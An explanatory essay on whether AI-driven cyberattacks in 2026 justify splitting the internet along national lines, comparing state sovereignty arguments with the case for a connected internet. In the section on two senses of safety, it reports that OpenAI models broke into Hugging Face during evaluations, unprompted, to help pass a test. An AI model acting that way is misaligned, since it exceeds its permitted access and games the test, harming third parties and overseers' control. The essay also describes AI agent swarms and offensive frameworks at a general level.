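# Could AI-driven cyberattacks fragment the internet, and would that help or hurt safety?

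## What internet fragmentation is and how AI has changed hacking

Internet fragmentation is the splitting of the global internet into parts that exchange less traffic, data or technology with one another. Governments have contributed to it for decades, usually to control speech, protect local companies or keep citizens' data out of foreign hands. In 2026, insecurity became a more pressing reason to fragment the internet. Artificial intelligence had made it far cheaper and faster to find and exploit software flaws, and in the autumn some governments took public services offline while under attack. The technology writer Azeem Azhar predicted in *The internet’s Wuhan moment* (2026) that the internet would emerge from this period safer and less open. Whether a less open internet would be safer is disputed, and the answer depends on how the internet's parts connect and what has changed for attackers.

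### How networks join up

The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks whose owners have agreed to carry one another's traffic. Internet providers, universities, companies and government departments run them, and nobody owns the whole. Each network holds blocks of addresses, the numbers machines use to find one another. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority gives large blocks to five regional registries, which share them out among networks.

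The Domain Name System translates website names into the addresses that computers use to reach them. When someone in Nairobi opens the website of a university in Osaka, the browser sends the site's name to a resolver, a machine usually run by that person's internet provider. The resolver contacts a root server, which directs it to the servers for Japan's .jp names. Those direct it to the university's own server, which returns the address. Nearly everyone uses the same root, so a name leads to the same place from Nairobi as from Lima.

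The browser then splits its request into packets, each labelled with the address, and the provider has to decide where to send them. It has no map of the internet, so it relies on announcements from other networks. Through a common procedure called the Border Gateway Protocol, every network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on to theirs. The provider picks one of the available routes, often the cheapest or the shortest. From Nairobi, the packets travel to the coast at Mombasa and into an undersea cable, one of several hundred that carry nearly all traffic between continents. They come ashore in another country, where another network carries them onward.

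Networks largely trust the route announcements they receive from each other. In 2008 Pakistan's government ordered providers to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom announced a false route to some of YouTube's addresses, meant only for use inside the country. The announcement leaked to a carrier in Hong Kong, which passed it on, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and was lost. The routing protocol does not take national borders into account, so it did not confine the block to Pakistan.

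The internet does have physical borders, though, at national gateways, the points where a country's networks connect to foreign ones. Some countries' borders are much easier to close than others. In Germany or the United States, many networks have their own foreign connections, and no single office could quickly shut them all. In China a few state-owned carriers handle nearly all international traffic, and in Iran a state company does. A government with few gateways can filter or cut the traffic that crosses them, while one with hundreds would have to rebuild its country's network first or persuade hundreds of companies to act for it.

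### Kinds of fragmentation

In *Internet Fragmentation*, a 2016 paper for the World Economic Forum, William Drake, Vinton Cerf and Wolfgang Kleinwächter sorted fragmentation into three categories that are still used: technical, governmental and commercial.

Technical fragmentation occurs when conditions in the internet's infrastructure stop machines from reliably exchanging packets. For example, the older address system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for the world's devices, and a machine with only a newer IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. A rival root for the domain name system would do more damage, since one name could lead to two different places. Governmental fragmentation comes from laws and orders that restrict what people can reach or send. Commercial fragmentation comes from business decisions with a similar effect,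 as when a film service blocks viewers in another country or a messaging company refuses to connect with its rivals.

Drake and colleagues also counted company firewalls as fragmentation, and acknowledged that some fragmentation is deliberate and harmless. A hospital that refuses all connections from abroad fragments the internet a little, and few people would mind. The argument is about how large the separated piece should be, who decides, and what can no longer cross its boundary.

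Three governmental measures come up throughout that argument, and they act on different things.

Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. Since 2015 Russian law has required companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data to keep it in databases in Russia, and in 2016 the authorities blocked the networking site LinkedIn for failing to comply. Such a law governs where data is stored, so packets can still cross the border.

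A national firewall is a system that filters traffic where a country's networks connect to the rest of the internet. China's is the best-known example. It returns false IP addresses for banned domain names, discards packets bound for banned addresses, and breaks off connections whose opening messages name a banned site.

A sovereign stack is a country's or bloc's own set of chips, cloud services, software and AI models, built to replace foreign ones. China has gone furthest here too. The Chinese company Huawei now sells AI chips, a cloud service, an operating system and AI models, a range it widened as American sanctions cut it off from US suppliers. A sovereign stack changes whose products handle data and packets, without interfering with either.

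### What AI has changed for attackers

A typical break-in through software takes three steps. The attacker finds a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that can be used in an attack. They then write an exploit, the code or procedure that uses the flaw. Finally, they run the exploit against as many targets as possible before the owners install the patch, the update that removes the flaw. Finding flaws and writing exploits used to take rare skill and a lot of time, which protected many badly made programs.

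The most visible change is that people find software flaws faster. One researcher working with AI took a week to find a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. Azhar reports an estimate by the security company Wiz that this would once have taken a world-class team months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a broader figure from Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone. That number needs some care, because the developers label almost any bug fix that might affect security as a vulnerability, and they were already issuing several hundred a month before this year. The rise is still steep, but it alarms Horne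 even though it counts flaws that defenders have fixed, which makes it evidence of AI helping the defence.

Hacking also takes less skill than it used to. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier recalls that in 1998, seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a United States Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks there was some bravado in this, but that whatever power they had came from knowing how the machines worked. Later, "script kiddies" ran tools that others had written, with little understanding of what they did. AI has gone much further in separating ability from skill. Most current systems, not just the best, can carry out attacks by themselves with little prompting, though they still do better in expert hands. Schneier's worry is partly moral. Doctors know how to poison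 people but almost never do, he argues, because their long training teaches them the profession's rules along with its knowledge. People who gain the ability to hack without the training don't learn such rules.

Developers try to make their models refuse such requests. Schneier does not expect this to work in the long term, because open-weight models keep improving and need not carry any restrictions. Anyone can download, run and alter these models. Azhar dates the narrowing of the gap between open-weight and closed models to August, when a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, came close to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back in April. But Azhar also finds plenty of attackers using closed commercial models, and some who use both kinds, with Anthropic's Claude for planning and cheaper models for the nonstop work. Controlling who may download a model would therefore not have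 stopped much of this year's activity.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, try many different ways into a system and are cheap enough to leave running. This answers a good objection from a reader who commented under Schneier's essay. The reader argued that a defence that stops one script kiddie stops all of them, so ten billion times as many should make no difference. That would be right if every attacker used the same method.

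According to Microsoft figures relayed by Azhar, a Chinese state-aligned group used a swarm of AI agents to make 2,900 login attempts a minute across more than 2,250 organisations, and gained control of cloud accounts in under three hours. Spread evenly, that is a little over one attempt a minute at each organisation. A security team watching only its own logins might notice nothing unusual, while anyone who could see all the organisations at once would see thousands of attempts a minute. An attack like this doesn't need a new vulnerability, only repeated attempts, which software can easily keep making.

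The NCSC described the same pattern on 24 November. Attackers have adopted "agentic offensive frameworks", packages that direct AI agents through a whole attack. Developers first made them for red teaming, in which an organisation has friendly hackers test its defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists six that the agency named, of which Artex has drawn the most attention. Attackers reportedly used Artex to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Compared with unaided hackers, the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. They can find a forgotten key in minutes when it might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

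Every weakness that the agency saw attackers use with the frameworks was an old one, and it judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The frameworks are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, but the agency warned that later ones might prioritise stealth. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture and a co-author of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, has separately warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

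Research that companies and academics released around August's Black Hat security conference also found AI adding speed and scale to familiar attacks, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). The experts Johnson (2026) interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, in the trade publication CyberScoop, think that established controls can largely contain the danger. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected the biggest change to come from AI that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. It also expected more attacks on unpatched systems. Autumn 2026 looks more like the second expectation, at least on the attackers' side.

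This could change. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from December, describes progress in the most advanced models as changing the risk for every organisation. A bigger change would come if AI defeated the encryption that every online payment and login depends on. *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by James Lindsay from 3 December, notes that Anthropic had just announced a break in lattice cryptography, a family of methods that experts had thought safe even from future quantum computers. Anthropic said the result has no practical consequence for today's security systems.

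### How much attacks have grown

Evidence that attacks have become cheaper does not show that they have become more common or more harmful. There is conflicting evidence on whether they have, in large part because people count different things over different months.

In June the agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, predicted that AI would transform both attack and defence, and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, also predicted that attackers would use newly found flaws faster and at greater scale. By November the British agency was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors.

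Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate, and many people suspect AI in a large share of the cases. One breach at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports, but reporting habits alone seem unlikely to explain a jump of this size. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (Newsweek, 2026). The head of Britain's NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the agency's November news release, *Cyber chief*.

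However, several measures of harm have stayed flat or fallen. Lindsay writes that ransomware incidents (in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and other destructive attacks have by some measures fallen in recent months, even as AI exposed more flaws. Lindsay cites *Judge the Cyber Apocalypse by the Data, Not the Headlines*, an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but does not say how large the fall was. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls of American adults that the research group Epoch AI ran with the pollster Ipsos in June and September, and finds no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

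The polls are good evidence about the summer but weak evidence about the autumn, because the rise that the British agency describes began in September and Japan's surge came in October. They also record only what individuals notice, and an employee may never hear that someone has taken over a company account.

Ransomware counts are a poor guide even in quieter times. Comparitech's *Ransomware attacks and trends from 2025* counts more than 7,400 attacks worldwide in 2025, about 32% more than the year before. Yet Techzine reported that the security company Kaspersky found the share of organisations hit by ransomware had fallen in every region that year. Both findings can be true because Comparitech adds up attacks, of which victims or authorities had confirmed only some 1,100, while Kaspersky measures the share of organisations hit. Techzine also notes that attackers have been moving towards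 selling access to networks, and that some notorious groups make headlines without using ransomware. Ransomware could therefore fall while break-ins rise, if thieves now prefer to copy data or sell access.

In October, CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. That figure alone doesn't show whether attacks have increased, since gangs could use AI in 84% of their attacks while the total fell. It also doesn't show how much AI contributed, since a "link" can be anything from a better-written phishing email to an attack that no human steered.

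Attackers did not cause some of the most visible disruption. In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, United and Delta airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. Officials said that neither hostile governments nor criminals were responsible, and Lindsay attributes the outages to organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. Serious thefts also happened that season, including the loss of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, so the reassuring figures do not justify complacency. Early in November, British officials said they had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of new flaws. Three weeks later, the same agency reported the marked rise. The two statements are consistent because the later one concerns old flaws, which agents were reaching faster.

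Attempted attacks have most likely multiplied since September and now reach many more organisations at once. There is still no evidence that total damage has risen in proportion, and the statistics for the autumn are only starting to arrive. If a government decides on its internet borders now, its decision will be based on evidence of attempted attacks.

### Two senses of safety and three positions

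In this debate, "safety" refers to two goals. One is protecting against cyberattacks, so that hospitals, banks and power companies keep working and keep their data. The other is preventing disasters caused by AI, including AI systems escaping human control and people using AI for mass harm. The goals overlap. During cybersecurity evaluations in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information that might help them pass the test. Azhar notes that nobody had told them to attack it, so the episode was both a security breach and a failure of control.

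The goals can also conflict. Suppose a country suffers fewer break-ins because it has cut most of its internet links to other countries. If it also stops sending incident reports abroad and shuts out foreign inspectors, its neighbours will know less about what its laboratories are building, and an agreement to limit dangerous AI will be harder to check.

The debate over what to do has three positions. Supporters of national borders online want states to filter foreign traffic, keep data at home and build their own software, so that attackers abroad can reach less and foreign suppliers have fewer chances to abuse their access. Supporters of a connected internet argue that attackers get past borders anyway, and that borders block the patches, warnings and inspections that defenders and AI negotiators depend on. Supporters of isolating critical systems would disconnect or tightly restrict the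 computers whose failure would kill people or halt a country, such as those that run power grids and water supplies, and leave the rest of the network open.

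## The argument for national borders online

Supporters of national borders online mostly want safety from cyberattack, and say little about preventing disasters caused by AI. Most of them also reached their views before AI could hack. Chinese leaders were defending each state's right to control its own networks in 2015. Russia passed a law in 2019 to make its networks separable, and Iran cut most of its people off from the global internet during wars in 2025 and 2026. European governments want much less than that, but they too signed a declaration on digital sovereignty in November 2025. Put together, their reasons make one argument:

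1. A state answers for the security of the people on its territory, so it must be able to close the gates through which others attack them. This is a judgement about what states are for, and evidence cannot settle it.
2. Many attackers work from abroad, where the victims' police cannot reach them. This is a factual claim, and few people dispute it.
3. Foreign suppliers of networks, software or AI give their home governments an off switch, which those governments might use. This is a factual claim about laws and past behaviour.
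4. Barriers at the border stop attacks, or at least slow the ones that spread by themselves. This is a factual claim that the record of firewalls and shutdowns can test.
5. Those barriers hurt attackers more than they hurt defenders. This is also a factual claim. Governments seldom state it, though their conclusion depends on it.

A state's duty to protect people gives it at most a right to close its borders online, and using that right could still make people less safe. Hostile hackers and unreliable suppliers also need different remedies. A firewall does not help a country whose cloud provider has cancelled its account, and a domestic cloud does not by itself keep hackers out.

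### A state's duty and its gate

China has developed the fullest version of the idea that a state may control the internet traffic crossing its borders. In December 2015 President Xi Jinping asked a conference in Wuzhen to respect every country's sovereignty over its own internet, which The Japan Times (2015) described as a bid for wider support for strict controls like China's. The government set out the doctrine formally in a 2021 paper for the United Nations, *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*. The paper defines sovereignty as a state's "internal supremacy and external independence" over the equipment, data and online activity in its territory. From this it derives a right to pass laws, a right to defend networks against outsiders, and a duty to protect the people and companies under the state's jurisdiction.

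The doctrine also includes duties to other states. One is due diligence, which means no state should knowingly let anyone use its territory to attack others. If every state did this, there would be much less need for border controls, because attackers would face the police at home. China also asks states to "prevent fragmentation of the Internet", so it presumably doesn't see its own firewall as fragmentation, though the firewall fits the usual definition.

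Hao Yeli, a retired major general in China's army, made a blunter case in *A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty*, writing that China is "forced" to keep its firewall. Hao argues that expecting China to take it down while online threats continue is like expecting a country facing daily terrorist attacks to disband its army. But Hao's list of threats includes not only cyberattacks but also "color revolutions", popular uprisings like those that toppled several post-Soviet governments.

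Hao's plan for dividing control has the same mixture. Hao proposes that states share authority over physical infrastructure and technical standards, and keep exclusive control only over a small core of law, political security and ideology. A government worried mainly about hackers would probably want tighter control over its power grid than over ideology. Hao did promise that China would scale down the firewall as security and trust improved, so a rise in AI-driven attacks would give China a reason to keep it.

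In July 2026 China extended its doctrine of cyber sovereignty to AI. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which its foreign ministry submitted to the United Nations, blames AI for lowering the threshold for cyberattacks. It also asks states to respect "digital sovereignty", including each country's right to choose its own AI technologies and suppliers. In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), the ministry presented digital sovereignty as the successor to cyber sovereignty. The older principle mainly justified control over networks, while the new one also covers the products that run on them.

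### Attackers beyond the reach of the police

Chinese officials said in 2015 that many attacks on China came from servers in developed countries such as the United States (China Daily, *Internet sovereignty should be respected*). A server's location is weak evidence of who is behind an attack, because attackers rent or hijack machines in other countries. Whoever is responsible, police need another government's help to seize a foreign server, and a hostile government won't give it. The victim's state controls only the connection. Cheap AI tools strengthen the case for borders because they allow more people abroad to attack, and those people are no easier to arrest.

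Iran acted on this argument in wartime. Israel struck the country on 13 June 2025, and four days later cyberattacks hit Iranian banks, radar and communications. The government then cut nearly all access to foreign networks but kept some domestic services running on the National Information Network, a state-run internal substitute for the internet. Government spokeswoman Fatemeh Mohajerani said, "Security is the main issue for all of us," according to Security Affairs' *Iran confirmed it shut down internet to protect the country against cyberattacks*. She cited the disruption of banks, a hacked cryptocurrency exchange, and enemy drones controlled over the internet.

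The most probing account of that decision is *From .com to .gov* (2025), by Imad Payande, who works in Tehran, and Hadyeh Charkameh of the University of Roehampton in London. Both are torn about the decision. Payande lived through the blackout. He spent hours trying to get a video link to a friend's mother, and listened to another friend dictate over the phone, letter by letter, the settings for a connection that evades censorship.

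Payande and Charkameh nevertheless take the security argument seriously. Banks and public services depend on networks, so an enemy will attack them, and the openness that makes the internet useful also lets the enemy in. A government at war must therefore give up some openness or some protection. They ask whether any society can "keep its digital windows open when missiles fly and servers burn", and report that even outspoken critics of censorship became unsure during the war. Democracies face the choice too. Ukraine, for example, has limited mobile connections in some areas because Russian drones were using them. They conclude that countries sometimes close their networks out of weakness, not only to control people.

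They also acknowledge that the blackout helped the government manage unrest and control information, and they fear that emergency powers are becoming the normal way to run the internet. They think that Iran's isolation before the war "seems to have only made it more vulnerable". Sanctions cut the country off from trusted suppliers, so it bought smuggled and second-hand equipment, some of it with hidden back doors, and they believe that attackers came in that way. The essay explains why a reasonable person might accept a shutdown during a war, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks the shutdown stopped.

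### The off switch

Supporters of borders can draw the opposite lesson from Iran's equipment, that a country should make its own before foreign suppliers stop selling to it. Russia's official case for its 2019 "sovereign internet" law rests on a similar fear. Officials began drills with telecom operators in July 2014, after the annexation of Crimea. Kolomychenko (2019) reports in *A sovereign guardian* that some participants thought the drills tested whether Russia's networks would survive if the West cut them off, while others thought they tested whether Russia could cut itself off.

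Officials kept to the first explanation. German Klimenko, President Vladimir Putin's internet adviser, pointed out to an interviewer that Crimea had already lost services from companies such as Microsoft and Google, The Moscow Times reported. The bill's sponsors blamed the "aggressive nature" of America's 2018 cybersecurity strategy in an explanatory note, which New America's *Russia's Plans for a National Internet* (2019) translates in full. Putin said the law's only aim was to cope with disconnection from a network "largely controlled from abroad", according to TASS's *Runet law developed to prevent cutting Russia from Internet* (2019).

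Parts of the law do fit that aim. It provides for a national domain name system in case foreign root servers become unavailable. Within days of losing access to every root server, resolvers in Moscow would be unable to find even Russian sites. The law also lets the state route domestic traffic away from foreign hubs in an emergency.

The weak point of this argument is the likelihood of such a disconnection. Putin himself thought the Americans would be fools to attempt it, judging by Meduza's *Putin explains why the Americans would be fools* (2019). American organisations run most of the root servers but have never used them this way. After the 2022 invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, to withdraw Russia's national domains, and ICANN refused. Companies that sell services have been much more willing to withdraw them than the bodies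 that run the internet's shared infrastructure.

European officials worry about those companies. After the Trump administration sanctioned the International Criminal Court's top prosecutor, Microsoft cancelled the prosecutor's email account, according to The Next Web's *Europe wants to make sure no one has a kill switch*. "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," said Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president in charge of technology. In a June 2026 speech, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, she said outside suppliers provide over 80% of the European Union's digital products, services and infrastructure.

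The Commission's response, proposed that month, includes a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of sovereignty for public-sector cloud services. At the highest levels, a provider must have European owners and staff and be free of foreign legal jurisdiction. American companies would struggle to meet that last condition because American law lets investigators request their customers' data wherever they store it.

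European advocates don't propose to filter foreign traffic at a national gateway. In the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, governments call self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable" and ask for the ability to act independently "where it matters most". An article in Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, objects that the declaration emphasizes building technology and overlooks the legal core of sovereignty, the final authority to make and enforce law. By that measure, Europe would not need to replace American companies if it could enforce its rules on them. The prosecutor's email shows the difficulty with this approach, since Microsoft also has to obey the US government.

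With AI, a supplier can cut countries off in a new way, by never giving them access to a product. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called it an atomic weapon for the digital era and argued that China had to build an equivalent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). Defenders without the best tool for finding flaws may have to wait for others to find and report them. Zhou's company sells security products, so it stands to gain from his argument.

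### Slowing what spreads by itself

Azeem Azhar's comparison of the internet's troubles to the start of a pandemic suggests that borders could also help by giving countries more time to respond. Suppose a self-spreading program doubles the number of machines it controls every hour, and a national firewall blocks 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get in. The program then needs about a thousand times as many machines abroad before one attempt succeeds. That takes about ten doublings, so the first infection arrives about ten hours later than it would without the firewall. After that, the program spreads inside the country as fast as it did outside.

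Ten hours could be enough to install a patch, if one exists and can get through the border. But if the program doubled every six minutes, the same firewall would delay it by only one hour. The argument is weakest for the fastest attacks, and it holds only if nobody launches the program inside the country or carries it in.

Governments tend to make a narrower claim about floods of junk traffic, which attackers send from huge numbers of hijacked devices to overwhelm a target. According to New America, a source familiar with the drafting of Russia's law told the Russian outlet RBC that the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, would take central control if a massive flood came from abroad. Filters at the gateways could discard such a flood before it reached Russian servers.

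### Telling security from censorship and industrial policy

Equipment that blocks floods of junk traffic can also block a newspaper's website. A firewall built for censorship may therefore give some protection against hackers, and a sincere security measure may end up silencing people. A government's motives still matter to outsiders because they help predict how it will use the equipment.

How a government defines a threat can indicate why it wants a border online. New America contrasts British programmes that filter malicious data with Russian security doctrine, which also treats online content as a threat to the state. Kolomychenko found that the equipment under Russia's law could block banned sites and reroute traffic, but regulators had not yet explained how it would defend against other threats. An analyst writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) thought the likely motive was growing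 public discontent and the authorities' falling ratings.

In *An Elucidating Report on: Management of Cyberspace and Communication Restrictions*, Iran's High Council for Human Rights (2026) defends the country's restrictions in January 2026, during nationwide protests, by citing cyberattacks on banks and public services. It also openly lists "reducing the speed of organizing unrest" among the aims, which applies the argument for slowing whatever spreads by itself to protesters.

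The timing of Iran's shutdowns only partly supports the security explanation. The June 2025 blackout came a day after a wave of cyberattacks, which fits. But Human Rights Watch (2026) points to a 12-day near-total shutdown in November 2019, when the authorities were lethally repressing protests and the country was not at war. *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026), by the conflict-monitoring group ACLED, dates the 2026 restrictions to protests, months before American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February.

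Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, defended the later blackout as the kind of urgent measure any country takes in war. Fact-checkers at Factnameh tested this claim against Internet Society records in *Abbas Araghchi's Misleading Claim About Internet Shutdown in Iran*. Of 306 nationwide shutdowns since 2019, governments imposed 196 to prevent cheating in exams and 38 during protests, while only seven were directly linked to war. No category in the count covers cyberattacks. The count shows that wartime shutdowns are unusual, but it cannot rule out a security motive in any single case, because a government may have several reasons for one shutdown.

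Who stays online during a blackout also helps show its purpose. Araghchi gave that interview over Zoom, and when the journalist asked why he had access, he said he was "the voice of Iranians". ASL19's *Who Controls Iran's Internet?* (2026) reports that during the 88-day blackout the authorities used an allowlist, which blocks all connections except those on the list, to keep state-affiliated bodies and diplomats connected. Some exemptions make sense for security, since a few connections are easier to watch than millions. But an allowlist aimed at security would favour hospitals, banks and the sources of software updates, whatever their politics. Civilian officials in Iran's own government rejected the system. Daily Herald's *Iran internet blackout tightens military's grip on civilian life* quotes an adviser to the communications minister as saying, "We absolutely do not accept a tiered internet."

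Industrial policy is harder to separate from security, because a supplier's nationality can be a security risk, as the prosecutor's email showed. It helps to look at how far a rule reaches beyond sensitive systems. The European cloud restrictions cover sensitive public-sector work in areas such as health care, finance and the courts, and leave private companies free to choose, which suits a security purpose. The same package also aims to win Europe a share of the growing market for AI chips and to triple its data centre capacity, goals that would be attractive even if nobody feared a foreign supplier cutting off service.

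Such a mixture has its own risk. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that companies sheltered from global competition may become uncompetitive. Public services could then be safe from being shut off from abroad but left with worse software.

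## The argument for keeping the internet connected

Supporters of a connected internet have long accused governments of exaggerating online threats to justify control. In *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) still thinks governments often did this, but he concedes that they "may genuinely have something to fear" now that AI is reducing the need for expert hackers.

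Komaitis spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open global internet. He thinks the threat makes isolation a worse idea than before, because no government can secure connected systems alone. Attackers take over badly defended machines in one country and use them against others. Defenders everywhere depend on standards, research and warnings from abroad. A country that loses access to these, or to the best defensive AI, becomes an easier target, and attackers can then use its machines to attack others.

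This argument is mostly about safety from cyberattack. It touches on preventing AI disasters once, when Komaitis predicts that autonomous agents and AI hacking tools will cross borders whatever governments do.

### Attacks through other people's machines

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. Moore's 2010 article *The Economics of Cybersecurity* describes one called Reactor Mailer, which used at least 220,000 infected computers a day and at its peak sent 60% of the world's spam. Attackers also used botnets to flood websites in Estonia and Georgia with traffic. The owners of the hijacked computers suffered less than the targets, so they had little reason to remove the infections.

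Attackers can also hide behind hijacked devices. In October 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association of teams that handle cyberattacks, drew attention to residential proxies, software that turns consumer devices into relays for other people's traffic, almost always without their owners' knowledge. An attacker abroad can use one to look like a household in the victim's country, so blocking foreign addresses would not stop the final connection to the victim.

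These cases show that attackers use other people's machines, but they don't show that most of those machines are in poorly defended countries. Rich countries have more devices and faster connections, which also attract attackers.

### Warnings from abroad

The first CERT, or computer emergency response team, was created in 1988 after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, showed that defenders needed to coordinate. FIRST, an association of such teams, followed in 1990 and now has more than 820 members in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Its members include national CERTs and teams at companies such as Google and Samsung. Serge Droz, one of its directors, compares the teams to firefighters who have to work together whatever their governments think of each other (Digital Watch's *CSIRTs*).

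One practical reason to keep the internet connected is that some attacks, such as an AI swarm's thinly spread login attempts, are visible only to people who can see many victims. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of AI in cybersecurity, treats the ability to spot such campaigns as a public good. Everyone benefits from it, but no organisation can produce it alone, so there is too little of it. The claim that there is too little is an analogy with the model's other results, which did not include a formal analysis of sharing between organisations.

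Defenders also need a shared way to identify vulnerabilities. The CVE system gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, so that a warning from Japan and a patch from California can refer to the same flaw. When the European Union's cybersecurity agency announced its own database in 2025, FIRST's chief executive, Chris Gibson, worried that Europe would go its own way and defenders would have to track two sets of numbers. In 2026 the agency agreed to take a senior role in the CVE programme instead, which Gibson called "really positive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* (2026). He also wants funding from outside the United States, which pays for the programme and came close to letting it lapse in 2025. Europe can therefore reduce its dependence on the United States without leaving the shared system.

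FIRST's *Position paper on cybersecurity developments within the UN context* asks governments for narrow exemptions from sanctions so that teams can share defensive information, since "a vulnerability exploited in one state today can be used in another tomorrow". Yet in March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended a team belonging to the Russian security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky (2022) protested that the decision undermined trust among experts. Cooperation between responders may therefore be least reliable during conflicts, when they need it most.

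### Countries without the best tools

Project Glasswing is the best evidence of what a country loses when it cannot use the strongest defensive AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos to search their own and open-source software for flaws. Chinese and Russian firms could not get access, because Anthropic does not serve companies controlled from those countries.

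*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used public vulnerability records to compare the firms that had Mythos with the excluded firms. The firms with Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the excluded firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. That share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws, while the number exploited stayed about the same. The result therefore does not show that attacks fell, but the extra disclosures did not help attackers either.

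Some of the benefit probably reached firms without access to Mythos. Independent researchers, whom companies pay for reporting flaws, now had to compete with Mythos at the firms that had it. Those who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. After the launch, more independent researchers were also credited with finding flaws in Chinese products. A country that made it harder for foreigners to study its software would lose this help.

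Mosk's results support the claim that excluded firms leave more flaws unfixed. They don't show that attackers hit those firms more often or used the firms' machines against other countries. The Chinese firms also follow different disclosure rules, so the comparison is less exact.

Other countries have been left out too. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) found no African organisation in the Mythos programme in June, although Anthropic did not name the 150 or so organisations it added that month. Anthropic expected equivalent models to spread within six to twelve months, which, according to the paper, would benefit attackers before poorly funded defenders. A Chinese open-weight model came close to matching Mythos after four months. Defenders can download it too, but they need people and computers to use it, and they have to fix the flaws they find.

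In these cases an American company excluded countries that were still connected to the internet. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes access to the best AI as part of national cyber defence, and warns that countries can lose that access. A supporter of national borders online could reasonably conclude that a country should build its own models. Komaitis's argument therefore depends on suppliers sharing their defensive tools more widely and on governments keeping their networks open.

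### Paying to protect the neighbours

Economists call a cost that falls on other people a negative externality. Hijacked computers create such costs, and Moore expects people to spend too little on preventing harm that others will bear. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) compares the problem to vaccination, which governments subsidise because it protects other people as well as the patient. Governments can also spend too little on security, since their voters pay for it but some of the benefit goes to foreigners.

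In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B each contain many hijacked devices. Each country's devices do $8 million of damage a year at home and $6 million in the other country. Either government could clean up its own devices for $10 million a year.

| Who cleans up | Yearly cost to A, including damage |
|---|---|
| Neither country | $14 million |
| Only A | $16 million |
| Only B | $8 million |
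| Both countries | $10 million |

Whatever B does, A saves $2 million by doing nothing, and the same is true for B. So both do nothing and lose $14 million each, although they would lose only $10 million each if both cleaned up. They need an agreement, and each needs a way to know that the other is keeping it.

Now suppose both countries build national firewalls that stop half of the damage from abroad. Without a clean-up, each loses $11 million plus the cost of its firewall. This is better than doing nothing if the firewall costs less than $3 million a year, but worse than a joint clean-up even if the firewall is free. The firewalls also reduce what each country would gain from a joint clean-up, from $4 million to $1 million, so the governments have less reason to negotiate one.

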